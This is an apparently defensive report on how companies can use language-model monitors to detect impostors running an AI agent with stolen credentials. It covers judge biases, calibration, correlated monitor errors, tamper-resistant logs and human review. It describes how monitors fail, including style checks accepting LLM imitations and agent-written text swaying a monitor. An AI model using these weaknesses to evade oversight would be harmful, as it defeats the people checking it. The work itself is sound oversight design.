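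The same seems to hold for human authors. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that a model assigns to words to decide whether two texts had the same author. This worked substantially better than prompting models of similar size for an answer. But *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that even the best systems were far from perfect. The systems that were best at finding an author among many were not the best at deciding whether two texts had the same author, which is what checking the head of payroll's message requires.

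An impostor can also use a language model to imitate the real author. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), authorship checks accepted about 95% to 97% of AI imitations of news articles and company emails when the imitating model had seen five samples. They accepted far fewer imitations of less formal writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. One possible reason for the difference is that formal emails vary too little between people, in which case the check might also accept a colleague's email. Before relying on writing style, a company should test whether the check accepts real messages from other staff.

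### Changes in order, wording and length

A verdict is hard to trust if it depends on details unrelated to the evidence. Awuni and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. Switching the order changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% of cases for Gemma 2. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so Gemma 2 was often choosing by position rather than content.

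These were open models from 2024. Order seems to matter less for the current models in Ansari and colleagues' experiment, where correcting for it did not change the average self-preference. The problem doesn't arise when a monitor judges one session at a time. But if the monitor compares a new session with an old one to decide whether the same agent ran both, the company should run the comparison in both orders and treat the result as inconclusive if the verdicts differ.

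Changes in wording affected close decisions most. When Ansari and colleagues removed the list of criteria from the judges' instructions, the judges preferred the same answer as before in 91.5% of pairs and chose the same top answer in 87.1% of cases, but they ranked all eight answers identically only 16.1% of the time. This suggests that rewording a monitor's instructions will mostly change its verdict on sessions near the alert threshold.

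Asking a judge to reason step by step, a common way to make it more careful, has doubtful benefits. In Kohli's experiment it lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and made the judges' errors more alike. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent improvement from a larger reasoning budget.

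Verdicts on the same input can also vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Kohli increased this randomness and found almost no change in the panel's accuracy, but individual verdicts can change without affecting the average. A company can check for this variation by running its monitor several times on the same sessions. Taking the majority verdict would reduce random variation but would not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

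Answer length has a more consistent effect. Among answers to the same medical question, one twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after Ansari and colleagues accounted for which model had written it. This isn't necessarily a bias, because longer answers may contain more useful information. They also tested conversations of two to eight turns and found no clear change in self-preference. An agent's log can contain hundreds of actions, so eight turns are little evidence of how a monitor would handle a full day's work.

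### What a confidence figure means

When a calibrated monitor reports 90% confidence that a session belongs to an impostor, it is right nine times out of ten. Staff may expect this accuracy, but Kohli cites research by Jiang and colleagues which found that model judges are poorly calibrated on items where people disagree. Agreement between several judges is not a safe substitute, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on one in 11 of their unanimous verdicts.

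Even a calibrated monitor can become badly overconfident when impostors are rarer in use than they were in its test. If impostors made up a quarter of the test sessions, a reported 90% probability of impersonation corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 27. When only one session in 10,000 is an impostor's, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.27%. The company has to recalculate the probability for its own base rate before showing it to staff.

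Confidence can still help in deciding what to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the statements that two models had both accepted from least to most certain, using scores computed from the models' internal activity. The ranking's AUROC for finding shared mistakes was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The models did not state these scores in words, so a company would have to test separately whether its monitor's stated confidence ranks sessions equally well.

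### Monitors from different families

Using a monitor from another developer can reduce favouritism, as Awuni and colleagues' results suggest, but it does much less to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models. With one kind of detector, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families, and the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike.

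A second monitor's accuracy usually matters more than how weakly its errors correlate with the first's. If two monitors each miss 20% of impostors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of impostors that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second monitor's misses to 10% reduces that share to 6.3%. A company should therefore choose the second monitor mainly for how well it detects impostors, and check which ones it misses.

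### Logs that the agent cannot write

A monitor that reads text written by the agent it watches can be influenced by that text. A company can reduce this problem by having its directory and payroll systems log each request in fixed fields, such as the time, the account, the record and the result. The agent still chooses which requests to make, but it can't add a reassuring description of them to the log.

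The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Longer answers had an advantage in the medical rankings, which suggests that a judge may respond to how much an agent writes. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code did worse on one test set when it also read the agent's explanations and tool results. The fixed fields still have to include the facts the monitor needs, such as who owns a computing job that the agent wants to cancel, and even a complete log can't show whether the agent or a thief used the agent's token.

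### Trained detectors and planted impostors

Training a detector for the task often works better than prompting a general model, but the advantage can disappear when the task changes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find statements that two models had both wrongly accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on, but 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The trained chess detector described earlier also did worse on new impostor strategies. A detector trained on past thefts may therefore fail to recognise later ones.

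Combining two models was also less useful than using one good detector. In the same experiment, a detector that read one model's internal activity did as well as one that read both. Detectors trained to recognise true statements did better, with an AUROC of 0.90. These methods require access to a model's internal activity, which many commercial services don't provide.

To measure Entra's detection rate, a company would need to stage thefts of an agent's credentials, and the same tests can show whether two monitors miss the same impostors. Two monitors that each miss 20% of 100 staged sessions would both miss about four on average if their errors are independent, and 12 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Treating eight or more shared misses as a sign of correlation would give the right answer more than nine times out of ten in either case.

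The planted sessions need to resemble real use. Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples written by people or other models can make a model look better at checking itself than it is, because the bias is strongest for actions the model has just taken. The company should therefore test the agent and monitor together, running them as it would in normal use.

### Human review of a sample

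People make mistakes too, but their mistakes seem to be less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide the equivalent of four to six independent votes, compared with just over two from nine models. The human estimate is rough because it assumes that the annotators are interchangeable. People also often disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 answer pairs.

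If one session in 10,000 belongs to an impostor, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including one. Ranking the sessions first makes better use of the reviewers' time. When Gorbett and colleagues' detector ranked the statements that two models had both accepted, 31% to 48% of the top tenth were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. On simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth would have found 78% of the shared mistakes.

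Those figures are for data similar to the detector's training data, and the ranking will be worse on unfamiliar cases. The company should therefore also give reviewers a small random sample. They will seldom find an impostor in it, but they can find legitimate work that the monitors scored wrongly, and may occasionally catch an impostor whose activity every monitor scored as normal.
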